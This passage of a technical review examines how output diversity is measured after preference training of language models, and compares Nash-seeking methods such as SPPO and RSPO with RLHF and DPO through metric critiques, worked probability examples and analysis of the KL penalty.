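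Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, extended the battery to 15 tasks and added the Vendi score. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate stages of training. Average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two fully trained versions, and the effective number of different responses from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of 16.

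Diversity of wording often moved in the opposite direction. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason before answering, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. EAD also penalizes repetition within each story, so a drop in that repetition may explain some of the rise. But Shypula and colleagues found a similar split with other models. On 100 story prompts, preference-tuned models scored 1.48 standard deviations higher in lexical diversity than models trained only on examples, but 2.39 lower in diversity of concept and theme, as judged by a language model. On programming tasks, both kinds of diversity fell. The study's results change again when it counts only valid outputs.

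In Tang and colleagues' comparison of SPPO and RSPO, a better Self-BLEU score could likewise go with a narrower range of ideas.

Newer work tries to capture wording and content together. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scores a set of responses by how hard each one is for a separate language model to predict, given the others. But researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the battery of metrics. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares studies of post-training and finds that they use "diversity" to mean quite different things, from word choice in summaries to the share of all valid answers that a model can produce.

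### Response length

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compares PPO and DPO with simpler reinforcement-learning methods based on the 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. The table shows five of the eight models trained from Llama-7B on a dialogue dataset.

| Method | Average length in tokens | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
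| REINFORCE with baseline | 47.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| RLOO, four samples | 60.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

PPO's distinct-1 score is about four times DPO's. But across all eight models, longer responses went with equal or lower scores, so length alone could account for the ranking. If the scores pool the 1,000 test responses, the PPO model used about 5,600 different tokens and the DPO model about 8,400, in six times as much text. Applying the EAD formula with a vocabulary of 32,000 then reduces PPO's advantage from about fourfold to 1.6-fold. Ahmadian and colleagues also appear to have used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. If so, these scores can't measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

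*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) tested a wider set of scores on six models' summaries of 500 news articles. Every score based on the ratio of different words to total words correlated strongly with length, while Self-BLEU correlated only weakly. But the summaries covered different articles, so they had little wording in common, and no model's Self-BLEU on the main dataset exceeded 0.05. Several answers to the same prompt overlap much more, so their Self-BLEU could depend more on length.

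One remedy is to cut all responses to the length of the shortest. The paper calls this crude, and impractical for leaderboards because adding a model with shorter answers would require recalculating every model's score. Truncation can also change the result. If a model begins every answer by restating the question before turning to different ideas, a short excerpt makes its answers look alike. The 200-token limit in Tang and colleagues' Self-BLEU calculation removes length differences above 200 tokens but not below, so a model averaging 80 tokens still has shorter answers than one averaging 200.

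### Number of samples

Suppose policy C chooses evenly among ten ideas. Policy D gives one idea 60% of the time and each of 40 others 1% of the time. With K samples, the expected number of different ideas is Σ (1 − (1 − pₘ)^K), where pₘ is the probability of idea m:

| Samples | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 26.4 |

Policy C appears more varied in 16 samples, but policy D appears more varied in 100. A typical user, who asks once or twice, would find C more varied, but someone searching hundreds of outputs for an unusual idea would get more from D.

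A pairwise score does not depend on K. Two samples express different ideas 90% of the time under policy C and 64% of the time under policy D, and drawing more samples only makes these estimates more precise. Shypula and colleagues adopted a pairwise score after finding that a count was misleading when models produced different numbers of valid programs. However, the pairwise score gives almost no weight to D's 40 rare ideas, which a large sample would reveal.

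### Opposite results from the same texts

Ecologists separate *richness*, the number of species in a habitat, from *evenness*, how equally individuals are spread among them. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, applied this distinction to language models with Rényi entropy, a family of measures controlled by a number α:

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) · log₂ Σ pᵢ^α

Here pᵢ is the share of words in a text that are word i. At α = 0 the formula gives the logarithm of the number of different words, so H₀ measures richness. At α = 2 it gives −log₂ Σ pᵢ², where the sum is the probability that two randomly chosen words are the same. H₂ is therefore much more sensitive to common words than to rare ones.

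Srivastava tested self-training, not preference training or Nash methods. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations and compared the text before and after. When the training text was sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, H₀ fell by 0.81 bits, which means 43% fewer distinct words, while H₂ rose by 0.94 bits on the same texts. H₀ fell and H₂ rose in all five repetitions.

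The model lost rare words, but H₂ rose because the model also used "the" less, cutting it from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words. The ten most common words, all function words such as articles and prepositions, accounted for essentially all of this rise. Someone who looked only at H₂ would report a gain in diversity that came from using fewer articles and prepositions.

Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU hardly reflected either change, moving by 0.024 and 0.019 in directions that varied between repetitions. By contrast, the model's perplexity on human text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, was 3.8 times as high as before. Sample size also mattered. The final model used *more* different words than the original in excerpts of up to 1,000 words, but fewer in long texts. Sixteen short answers to a single prompt may total no more than 1,000 words.

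These measures describe word frequencies in long pooled texts, so their values do not apply to per-prompt diversity. But the same division between richness and evenness separates policies C and D, and it could arise for any trained policy.

### Temperature, top-p and sampling defaults

Language models produce text one token at a time, and two settings affect which token is chosen. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favors tokens that were already likely. Top-p (nucleus) sampling then keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach p.

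Temperature and top-p can both reverse a ranking. Suppose a single token determines which idea a response from policy C or D expresses. At temperature 1, 100 samples from C contain 10 distinct ideas, and 100 from D contain about 26. At temperature 0.6, C still gives 10 because its ideas are equally likely, but the probability of D's main idea rises from 60% to 96%, and D's expected count falls to 5. Adding a top-p of 0.95 leaves D with only its main idea, because that idea's probability already exceeds 95%. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model, although Olmo 3's developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the pretrained version.

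Decoding settings also have a large effect on the diversity scores of real models. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), the same OLMo model scored 0.323 on distinct-2 with greedy decoding and 0.534 with nucleus sampling. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a higher temperature mostly varies phrasing and often makes text incoherent before it adds many new ideas. They therefore compare models over a range of temperatures, which also shows whether one model's apparent advantage disappears when the other samples at a higher temperature.

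One of Srivastava's models, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, came with an easily overlooked default setting, a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Over nine generations of training on truncated samples, H₂ rose by 0.47 bits with the penalty but fell by 1.18 bits without it.

### What a fair test must report

Besides training a Nash-seeking and a reward-based model from the same starting point under matched conditions, a fair test should report at least:

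- **Per-prompt scores for the starting model as well as both trained models.** Without the starting model, readers can't tell whether Nash-seeking training preserved variety or merely lost less of it.
- **At least one score for wording and one for meaning.** The report should state the longest word sequence counted or the rule for grouping meanings, and check a sample of the groups against human judgment.
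- **The average response length of each model**, with scores recalculated on responses of similar length and any truncation stated.
- **The number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt**, which must be the same for every model.
- **Temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and the handling of random seeds**, with results at more than one temperature. Srivastava cites a case in which sampling software reused the same random draws across requests and caused an apparent collapse in vocabulary.
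- **The win rate of the same samples**, because incoherent text can also score as diverse.
- **The variation between prompts and between repeated training runs.** With only one run per method, a difference in diversity could come from the random seed.

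## What has been measured on Nash-trained language models

Few published experiments on Nash-trained language models come near that standard. The closest is by Tang and colleagues. After each of three training rounds, they measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording. Other researchers working on Nash-seeking training, including some who promise more variety, mostly report their models' win rates.

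### Self-BLEU over three rounds

Tang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with plain SPPO and with RSPO under three penalties: reverse KL, forward and reverse KL combined, and chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence penalizes a response more steeply than KL does as its probability rises above its reference probability. They sampled 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt and computed Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) on the first 200 tokens of each response.

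| Training | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length-controlled win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, no penalty | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| RSPO, reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% |
| RSPO, forward and reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% |
| RSPO, chi-squared | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

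Plain SPPO became slightly more repetitive in each round, while all three versions of RSPO became less repetitive. The four models were almost equally repetitive after round 1, but by round 3 the reverse KL version of RSPO had a repetition score 0.067 lower than SPPO's.

Some invented percentages illustrate the size of the difference, assuming Self-BLEU counts sequences of up to four words. If 95% of a response's single words, 85% of its word pairs, 70% of its three-word sequences and 58% of its four-word sequences also occur in the other 15 responses, the score is about 0.76. Overlaps of 93%, 79%, 62% and 50% give 0.69. These examples suggest that the difference would be noticeable but not dramatic. With the most varied model in the table, about half of a response's four-word sequences would still appear in the other responses to the same prompt.

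The scores also cover only the first 200 tokens of each answer, or roughly 800 characters of English, whereas SPPO's answers averaged 2,163 characters in round 3. A model that varied only its opening sentences would therefore look diverse. Most answers reach the limit, though, so differences in length probably explain little of the gap.

The comparison is good evidence that a penalty can make SPPO's wording more varied, at least on this base model. Because every model in the table is Nash-seeking, the comparison doesn't show whether SPPO is more varied than a reward-based method. It also doesn't support the idea that the Nash target is enough by itself to keep wording varied, because the only method without a penalty was the most repetitive in every round.

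Some details make the individual rows harder to interpret. The win rates for SPPO are the ones its developers published. Tang and colleagues also trained SPPO themselves and got 26.4%, 28.4% and 29.2%, but they do not specify which set of models produced the Self-BLEU scores. The reverse KL penalty had a weight of 0.5 and the chi-squared penalty had a weight of 0.1, so the small effect of the chi-squared penalty may be due to its lower weight. The paper also does not report the sampling temperature for the 16 responses. However, two of SPPO's designers co-wrote the paper, which makes a carelessly run SPPO baseline less likely.

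Tang and colleagues add that forward KL was the exception and did not improve diversity, but they give no score for a model trained with forward KL alone. They attribute the failure to their estimation method, which required clipping large values to keep training stable. In their toy experiment, a forward KL penalty kept the samples spread out, but this result evidently did not carry over to a language model.

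### What the comparison leaves out

The most serious omission is a diversity measurement of the starting model. SPPO's Self-BLEU barely changed between rounds 1 and 3, but this does not establish that Nash-seeking training preserves variety, because diversity may already have fallen during round 1. Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate was 17.1% before training, and SPPO made 7.7 of its 11.4 points of improvement in the first round. If diversity fell at a similar pace, most of the loss had already happened by the first measurement. Without a measurement of the starting model, it is also unclear whether the reverse KL model ended up more varied than the model it started from or only recovered part of an earlier loss.

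The comparison also includes no PPO or DPO model, and results from other papers can't substitute for one. *AdvisorQA* (2024) trained Llama-2 models to give personal advice and reports their Self-BLEU. Its PPO models gave more varied advice than either its DPO models or the models trained only on examples. But all of its scores are between 0.40 and 0.47, far below any in the table above. The two papers used different prompts, base models and procedures, so a PPO score from one can't be compared with an SPPO score from the other.

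Even the direction of the effect varies. Kirk and colleagues found that PPO greatly reduced per-prompt diversity in summaries, the opposite of the pattern in *AdvisorQA*. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found that RLHF lowered diversity in most but not all of its settings. Training PPO or DPO on the same prompts is therefore more reliable than assuming how it usually behaves.

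The comparison doesn't measure meaning either, so Self-BLEU might have fallen because the reverse KL model offered more ideas or because it phrased the same ideas in more ways. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* scores wording, meaning and sentence structure separately, using the prompts of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. One of its results shows why diversity shouldn't be inferred from a method's design. SPL, a competing method, splits the KL penalty into entropy and cross-entropy parts so that developers can weight them separately, but it produced the lowest diversity of all the methods compared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

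Using more measures of wording diversity would also help. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sampled 25 responses to each of 200 UltraFeedback prompts and calculated entropy, Self-BLEU, distinct-1 and distinct-2 from the same responses. Agreement among these scores would rule out a result that depends on one formula, but none of them can distinguish a new idea from a new phrasing.

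Tang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, but report only win rates and response lengths for them. Adding a reverse KL penalty raised the length-controlled win rate after three rounds from 38.8% to 43.7% on Llama and from 50.5% to 51.8% on Gemma. The same kind of penalty added 5.7 points on Mistral. Since the win-rate gain was only 1.3 points on Gemma, the diversity gain might also be smaller on other models.

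Finally, the scores have no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if Self-BLEU varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prompts were the only source of error, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.005. SPPO's rise of 0.007 over three rounds could then easily be noise, but the gap of 0.067 between SPPO and the reverse KL version would be too large to be noise. Using the same prompts for both models would probably reduce the error further.

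That calculation ignores differences between training runs. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, repeated each run three times. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the standard deviation of the length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points. The chi-squared version's 1.5-point lead over SPPO is within that range. These deviations don't measure how much Self-BLEU varies between runs.

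If the Nash target itself preserves variety, the effect should be largest on prompts where no response beats all the others, and absent where one does. An average over all AlpacaEval prompts would hide any such difference. Measuring the two groups separately would test the theory much more directly than adding another overall score.

### The original NLHF experiments

The first NLHF experiments included a model trained with RLHF, but the researchers compared only the quality of the models' outputs. They trained thirteen models to summarize Reddit posts, one with RLHF and twelve on a preference model in various ways, and compared these and the starting model in pairs. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair. The RLHF model beat the starting model 99% of the time, and the best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model 60% of the time.

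A diversity score for these models would have been hard to interpret anyway. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.05 for RLHF, where it was set against a reward, and 0.008 for the Nash-seeking models, where it was set against a probability of winning. The researchers also caution that a fair comparison is difficult because the RLHF model used a reward model and the others used a preference model.

The experiments did produce a second set of results that subtracts each model's KL penalty from its win rate. This is the nearest they come to measuring how far training narrowed the policy, but distance from the starting model is not the same as a loss of variety. Suppose the starting model gives one idea half the time and each of ten other ideas 5% of the time. A trained model that always gives the first idea has a KL divergence of log 2 from the starting model. So does one that drops the first idea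 and gives the other ten equally often:

one idea: log(1/0.5) = log 2
ten ideas: log(0.1/0.05) = log 2

### SPPO, DNO, INPO and their successors

SPPO, DNO and INPO became known for their AlpacaEval win rates, and papers that build on them tend to repeat those win rates. Tang and colleagues and *S-SPPO* both list SPPO's published win rates beside their own, but neither quotes a diversity score from the original SPPO paper. The Self-BLEU scores above are new measurements.

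Wu and colleagues compare their multiplayer method, MNPO, with DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy), SPPO, INPO and the starting model, all at 9 billion parameters. Their main results do not measure how much a model's answers to one prompt differ, so they cannot show how the methods compare on diversity. The results cover AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the starting model scored 50.2%, DPO 54.4%, SPPO 56.0%, INPO 56.1% and the main version of MNPO 57.3%.

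When Wu and colleagues say that MNPO gives better coverage of "diverse preference structures", they mean differences between evaluators. One version of MNPO trains several policies against one another, each with its own reward model. Even if those policies gave very different answers, a user who talks to only one of them might not see any variety.

They also suggest that MNPO is especially useful for problems that require handling several solution strategies. Their evidence is that the MNPO model scored 3.33% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the starting model and the four baselines scored zero. The AIME has 30 problems, so the MNPO model solved one, which doesn't show that it uses a wider range of strategies. To test that, researchers would have to sample many solutions to the same problem and count the different methods among the correct ones.

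Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can miss good answers during training because it learns only from those its current policy already tends to give. In the worst-case example they construct, the number of samples needed to learn about answers the policy rarely produces grows like e^(1/(4β)), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 150 samples at β = 0.05 and 72 billion at β = 0.01.

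Their remedy adds a second policy, the explorer, which looks for responses on which the main policy could still be badly wrong. The theoretical algorithm is ENPO, and the practical version is DENPO. They compared DENPO with INPO and with XPO, a reward-based method that adds an exploration term to online DPO. All three started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the best DENPO setting reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.9%, compared with 45.8% for INPO's best and 40.8% for XPO. Their other main results are AlpacaEval win rates from a second judge and scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

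More varied training samples may not produce a more varied final model. The explorer gives DENPO a wider range of answers to learn from, but the loss also contains a term that raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses. Training samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, both of which favor answers that are already likely, so reinforcing these samples would tend to narrow the policy. Only sampling from the finished model can show which effect is stronger.

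Win rates say little about collapse, as one of INPO's failures in these experiments shows. At the largest step size, INPO's length-controlled win rate fell to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%, and its MT-Bench score dropped from 6.6 to 5.4. The model might have collapsed to a few poor answers or drifted into varied but incoherent text. Only a diversity score could distinguish these cases, since both kinds of output would lose comparisons.

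Both papers also used reward models in training. Wu and colleagues used ArmoRM for the main version of MNPO, and Nan and colleagues used a model from the Skywork-Reward series. Preferences derived from a single score cannot form a cycle, so if the trained models' outputs are diverse, the reason can't be that the preferences required a mixture of responses.

The table summarizes what each set of experiments reports in its main results.

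| Experiments | Nash-seeking methods | Reward-based methods | Quality measures | Output diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NLHF | Nash-MD, self-play and variants | RLHF | Pairwise win rates | None |
| Wu and colleagues | SPPO, INPO, MNPO | DPO, SimPO | Win rates, MT-Bench, accuracy tests | None |
| Nan and colleagues | INPO, DENPO | XPO | Win rates, MT-Bench | None |
| *S-SPPO* | SPPO, S-SPPO | Iterative DPO | Win rates, MT-Bench, accuracy on GSM8K | None |
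| Tang and colleagues | SPPO, RSPO | Iterative DPO, SimPO | Win rates, MT-Bench, reward-model scores | Self-BLEU, for SPPO and RSPO only |

None of these five studies compares a Nash-seeking method with a reward-based method on the same measure of diversity. The three-color experiment does, but only for one-word answers.

### S-SPPO and near-identical responses

*S-SPPO* makes the most explicit claim about diversity. It starts from PairRM's overconfidence when comparing near-identical responses. It used a sentence-embedding model to measure the similarity S between winning and losing responses, where 1 means the same meaning. PairRM often produced win rates far from 50% even when S was above 0.9, although one would expect rates near 50% for responses that mean almost the same thing. Two other embedding models showed the same pattern.

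This matters for diversity because SPPO treats those win rates as exact targets. In the settings that *S-SPPO* reports, the loss multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 1,000 to get the desired change in a response's log-probability, so a response with an 80% win rate has a target of +300. A 400-token response in which each token has a probability of about 60% has a log-probability of about −204, so it cannot rise by more than 204 even if the model gives that response every time. Training stops long before reaching such a target, but until then an arbitrary preference between two paraphrases keeps pushing probability toward one of them.

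S-SPPO's first correction moves the target toward 50% when the two responses are similar:

corrected win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (original win rate − 1/2)

With S = 0.95, a win rate of 80% becomes 51.5%, and the target falls from +300 to +15. This should reduce arbitrary swings between paraphrases, so it may help preserve variety of wording. Pairs that express different ideas keep most of their margin, so the correction does less to prevent the loss of a whole idea.

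The correction also does not change which prompts call for a mixture. If it is applied to each pair separately, a win rate above 50% stays above 50% unless the two responses are rated as identical in meaning. Majority preferences therefore keep their direction, so any majority winner or cycle remains.

What can change is the balance within a mixture, and not always toward more variety. Suppose A and A′ are paraphrases with S = 0.95 and B is a different idea, with a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats A′ 60% of the time, and A′ beats A 90% of the time. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

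| | Margin between A and B | Margin between B and A′ | Margin between A′ and A | Equilibrium probability of A / A′ / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Corrected | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 |

The original equilibrium expresses idea B two-thirds of the time. After the correction, the two paraphrases of B together make up five-sixths of the output. This may well reflect the preferences better, since the 90% preference for one paraphrase over the other was probably an error. But the output is now more concentrated on one idea, so a better-calibrated preference model does not necessarily produce a more varied policy.

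The second correction is the one that *S-SPPO* links to diversity. After a language model processes a response, its last layer holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text. S-SPPO adds the following term to the loss, where h is the hidden state scaled to length 1:

λ · h(winning response) · h(losing response)

The product is largest when the two hidden states point in the same direction, so minimizing it pushes them apart, with a strength set by λ. The researchers worry that the first correction weakens the training signal so much that the model would represent different responses almost identically, and this term is meant to prevent that.

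Keeping representations apart does not ensure varied outputs, because the term contains no response probabilities. A policy could give the winning response 99.9% of the time and still represent the losing one completely differently when processing its text. Changing the hidden states may affect what the model writes, since both depend on the same parameters, but the term doesn't require that effect to increase variety. It could even help the model distinguish the two responses and make the losing one less likely.

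The paper's impact statement nevertheless lists "Preserved Diversity" as a benefit and says the method "ensures the model retains its variety". No experiment in the paper or its appendices measures diversity. The appendices examine the choice of embedding model, the amount of computation required, the value of λ and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The "collapse" that the paper attributes to SPPO is a drop in its Arena-Hard win rate from 31.0% to 29.8%, not a loss of diversity in its answers.

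The corrections can raise win rates. On Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.8% after three rounds. Correcting the targets alone raised it to 46.2%, adding only the repulsion term raised it to 45.2%, and using both raised it to 47.5%. The 0.4-point gain from the repulsion term alone is smaller than the variation between runs that Nan and colleagues found with other methods. Sampling several responses per prompt from each of the four models would show whether the repulsion term affects diversity, and whether it does so without the corrected targets.

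### Models already available for a direct comparison

Some of the missing comparisons would require no new training. SPPO's developers have released their trained models, and Snorkel AI has released a model that also started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and was trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, using PairRM to choose the winners. Tang and colleagues included the Snorkel model in their quality comparisons but not in their Self-BLEU measurements. Adding it would take 12,880 responses, 16 for each of 805 prompts. The starting model is also public, so the same procedure could supply both of the most important missing comparisons.

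Other researchers have already rescored the released SPPO models, but for quality rather than diversity. *S-SPPO* reports a length-controlled win rate of 34.9% for the final Mistral version with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, compared with the published 28.5% from an earlier GPT-4 judge. This 6.4-point difference is larger than the gain from adding reverse KL to SPPO. A diversity comparison would be easier to repeat because self-BLEU and embedding distance don't require a GPT-4 judge.

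The Snorkel model is an imperfect match for SPPO because its developers trained it separately and its answers average 2,736 characters, about a quarter more than SPPO's. *S-SPPO* describes a closer match, an iterative DPO baseline that uses the same response generation method, training pipeline and checkpoint selection rule as SPPO and differs only in the loss. With PairRM supplying the preferences for both, a difference in diversity between those two models would be much easier to attribute to the loss than one between models from separate projects.

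## Whether the Nash objective or something else explains the gains

If an SPPO or Nash-MD model gave more varied answers than a PPO or DPO model, the Nash objective would be only one possible reason. The models would probably also differ in the strength of the KL penalty that kept them near the reference policy, the scale of the payoffs they learned from, how recently their training responses were generated, and which model judged those responses. Any of these differences can change diversity, even without a game between policies.

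### The same coefficient in both methods

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 1/2 each, people prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and both methods use a penalty coefficient of 0.1. If the Nash policy answers A with probability a, the two win rates against it are

P(A ≻ π) = 0.5a + 0.6(1 − a) = 0.6 − 0.1a
P(B ≻ π) = 0.4a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5 − 0.1a

The difference is 0.1 for any a. In the regularized game of Munos and colleagues, the equilibrium multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(P(y ≻ π)/0.1). The odds of A are therefore exp(0.1/0.1) ≈ 2.7, so A has a probability of 73%.

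In RLHF, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The odds of A are exp(0.405/0.1) ≈ 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, so the probability of A is about 98%.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the Nash policy answers B 27% of the time and the RLHF policy 2% of the time, but the game does not cause this difference. A is the majority winner, so without a penalty both methods would always answer A. A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's against any opponent, including the fixed reference policy, so a reward-based method that used the win rate against the reference policy as its reward would also answer B 27% of the time. The policies differ because the Nash method applies the coefficient to this gap in win rates, while RLHF applies it to a gap in log-odds, which is about four times as large. Raising the RLHF coefficient to about 0.41 makes the two policies identical.

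Equal coefficients therefore don't mean equal optimization pressure, and comparisons with unequal coefficients can also be misleading. With the coefficients from the original NLHF experiments (0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the Nash-seeking models), A in this example would have a probability of 99.97% under RLHF and 99.9996% under the Nash method, so the Nash policy would be more concentrated.

No single RLHF coefficient reproduces the Nash policy on every prompt. The table shows how often each policy answers A as the majority preferring A grows.

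| People who prefer A | Nash, coefficient 0.1 | RLHF, coefficient 0.1 | RLHF, coefficient 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 73.1% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 95.3% | 99.9999% | 96.8% |
| 95% | 98.9% | over 99.9999% | 99.93% |

With two responses, the gap in win rates can't exceed one half, but log-odds have no upper limit. When 95% of people prefer A, the Nash policy gives B about 16 times as often as the RLHF policy does, even if the two are matched on the 60% row. The Nash policy does preserve more diversity, but mainly by keeping answers that few people want.

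Changing the payoff can also restore variety in reward-based training without an opponent. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give extra reward to good responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reference policy gives one 90% and the other 10%. Ordinary RLHF keeps that 90–10 split for any β above zero. Adding β · log 9 to the rarer response's reward makes the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their method improved diversity in language models without lowering quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the best policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

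### Matching the divergence that training reaches

A fairer comparison trains each method at several coefficients, measures the KL divergence between each trained policy and the reference policy, and compares diversity at equal divergence. In the 60–40 example, with both coefficients at 0.1, the divergence is 0.11 for the Nash policy and 0.61 for the RLHF policy, so those two runs shouldn't be compared directly.

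*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its method, KLQ, with PPO on summarization and dialogue by varying the penalty coefficient and plotting the reward-model score against the divergence at the end of training. The two methods performed very similarly, and the paper attributes most of the remaining differences to noise. The same plot with a diversity score in place of the reward could help test whether the Nash objective explains the gains, but none of the experiments on Nash-trained models described above includes one.

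Matching the average divergence over all prompts is not quite enough, because RLHF and the Nash policy can still differ on individual prompts. For example, with one 60–40 prompt and one 95–5 prompt, both with a uniform reference, RLHF needs a coefficient of about 0.52 to match the Nash policy's average divergence. On the close prompt, RLHF then gives the minority answer, B, 31% of the time, compared with 27% for the Nash policy. On the lopsided prompt, the figures are 0.3% and 1.1%. RLHF therefore keeps more variety than the Nash policy where people disagree most, but less where they mostly agree. Researchers could separate these cases by grouping prompts by majority size.

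The reference policy also matters. If it is uniform over n responses, then

KL(π ‖ μ) = log n − H(π),

where H is entropy. Two policies with the same divergence then have the same entropy by definition, so the comparison can't favor either method. Real reference policies are far from uniform, and equal divergence leaves room for real differences in variety.

The direction in which researchers measure divergence also matters. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, an average over the trained policy's outputs, so it is not very sensitive to answers that the policy has stopped giving. The forward KL is an average over the reference policy's outputs and rises steeply when such answers disappear. When *ARMOR* (2026) raised the coefficient on a reverse KL penalty, the reverse KL fell quickly, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. Two models matched on reverse KL may therefore cover very different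 shares of the reference policy's answers, so a comparison should report both measures.

### What the opponent adds

The opponent does matter when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier worked example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 70%. The table compares the Nash policy with one that maximizes its win rate against the fixed, uniform reference policy. Both payoffs are win rates.

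| Coefficient | Nash policy (A / B / C) | Divergence | Fixed opponent (A / B / C) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% / 44% / 20% | 0.05 | 21% / 58% / 21% | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 49% / 35% / 16% | 0.09 | B over 99.9% | 1.10 |
| Approaching 0 | 50% / 33% / 17% | 0.09 | B always | 1.10 |

Against a fixed opponent, B has the highest win rate no matter how often the policy already chooses it. In the Nash game, the opponent also chooses B more often as the policy does, which makes A more attractive and keeps the policy from concentrating further on B. As the penalty weakens, the Nash policy's divergence levels off at 0.09, while the policy trained against the fixed opponent converges to a single answer.

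Lowering the penalty coefficient in steps would therefore make the comparison between prompts with and without a majority winner more informative. As the coefficient falls, variety from the penalty should shrink on both kinds of prompt, but variety from the Nash target should remain on prompts without a winner.

### Two accounts of the KL penalty

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty helps or harms diversity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, blame it for the loss of diversity in RLHF and DPO. If a share p of people prefers one of two responses, they show that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

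reference probability × (share of people who prefer it)^(1/β)

β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, an 80% majority gets 99.9999% of the output.

Their explanation is that the penalty does two jobs at once. It splits into a cross-entropy and an entropy:

KL(π ‖ μ) = H(π, μ) − H(π)

Penalizing the cross-entropy H(π, μ) favors responses that the reference policy finds likely. The entropy H(π) enters with a minus sign, so the penalty also rewards spreading probability out. One coefficient controls both effects, and developers who want more spread must also accept a stronger pull toward the reference policy. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, α, and keeps β for the cross-entropy. The best policy is then proportional to

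(reference probability)^(β/α) × (share of people who prefer it)^(1/α)

At α = 1, people's preferences keep their original proportions, apart from the reference policy's influence. A larger α also evens out the reference policy's probabilities. If the reference policy gives two equally popular responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, ordinary RLHF leaves them unchanged, but SPL with α = 2β reduces the odds from 9:1 to √9:1, or 3:1, which gives probabilities of 75% and 25%.

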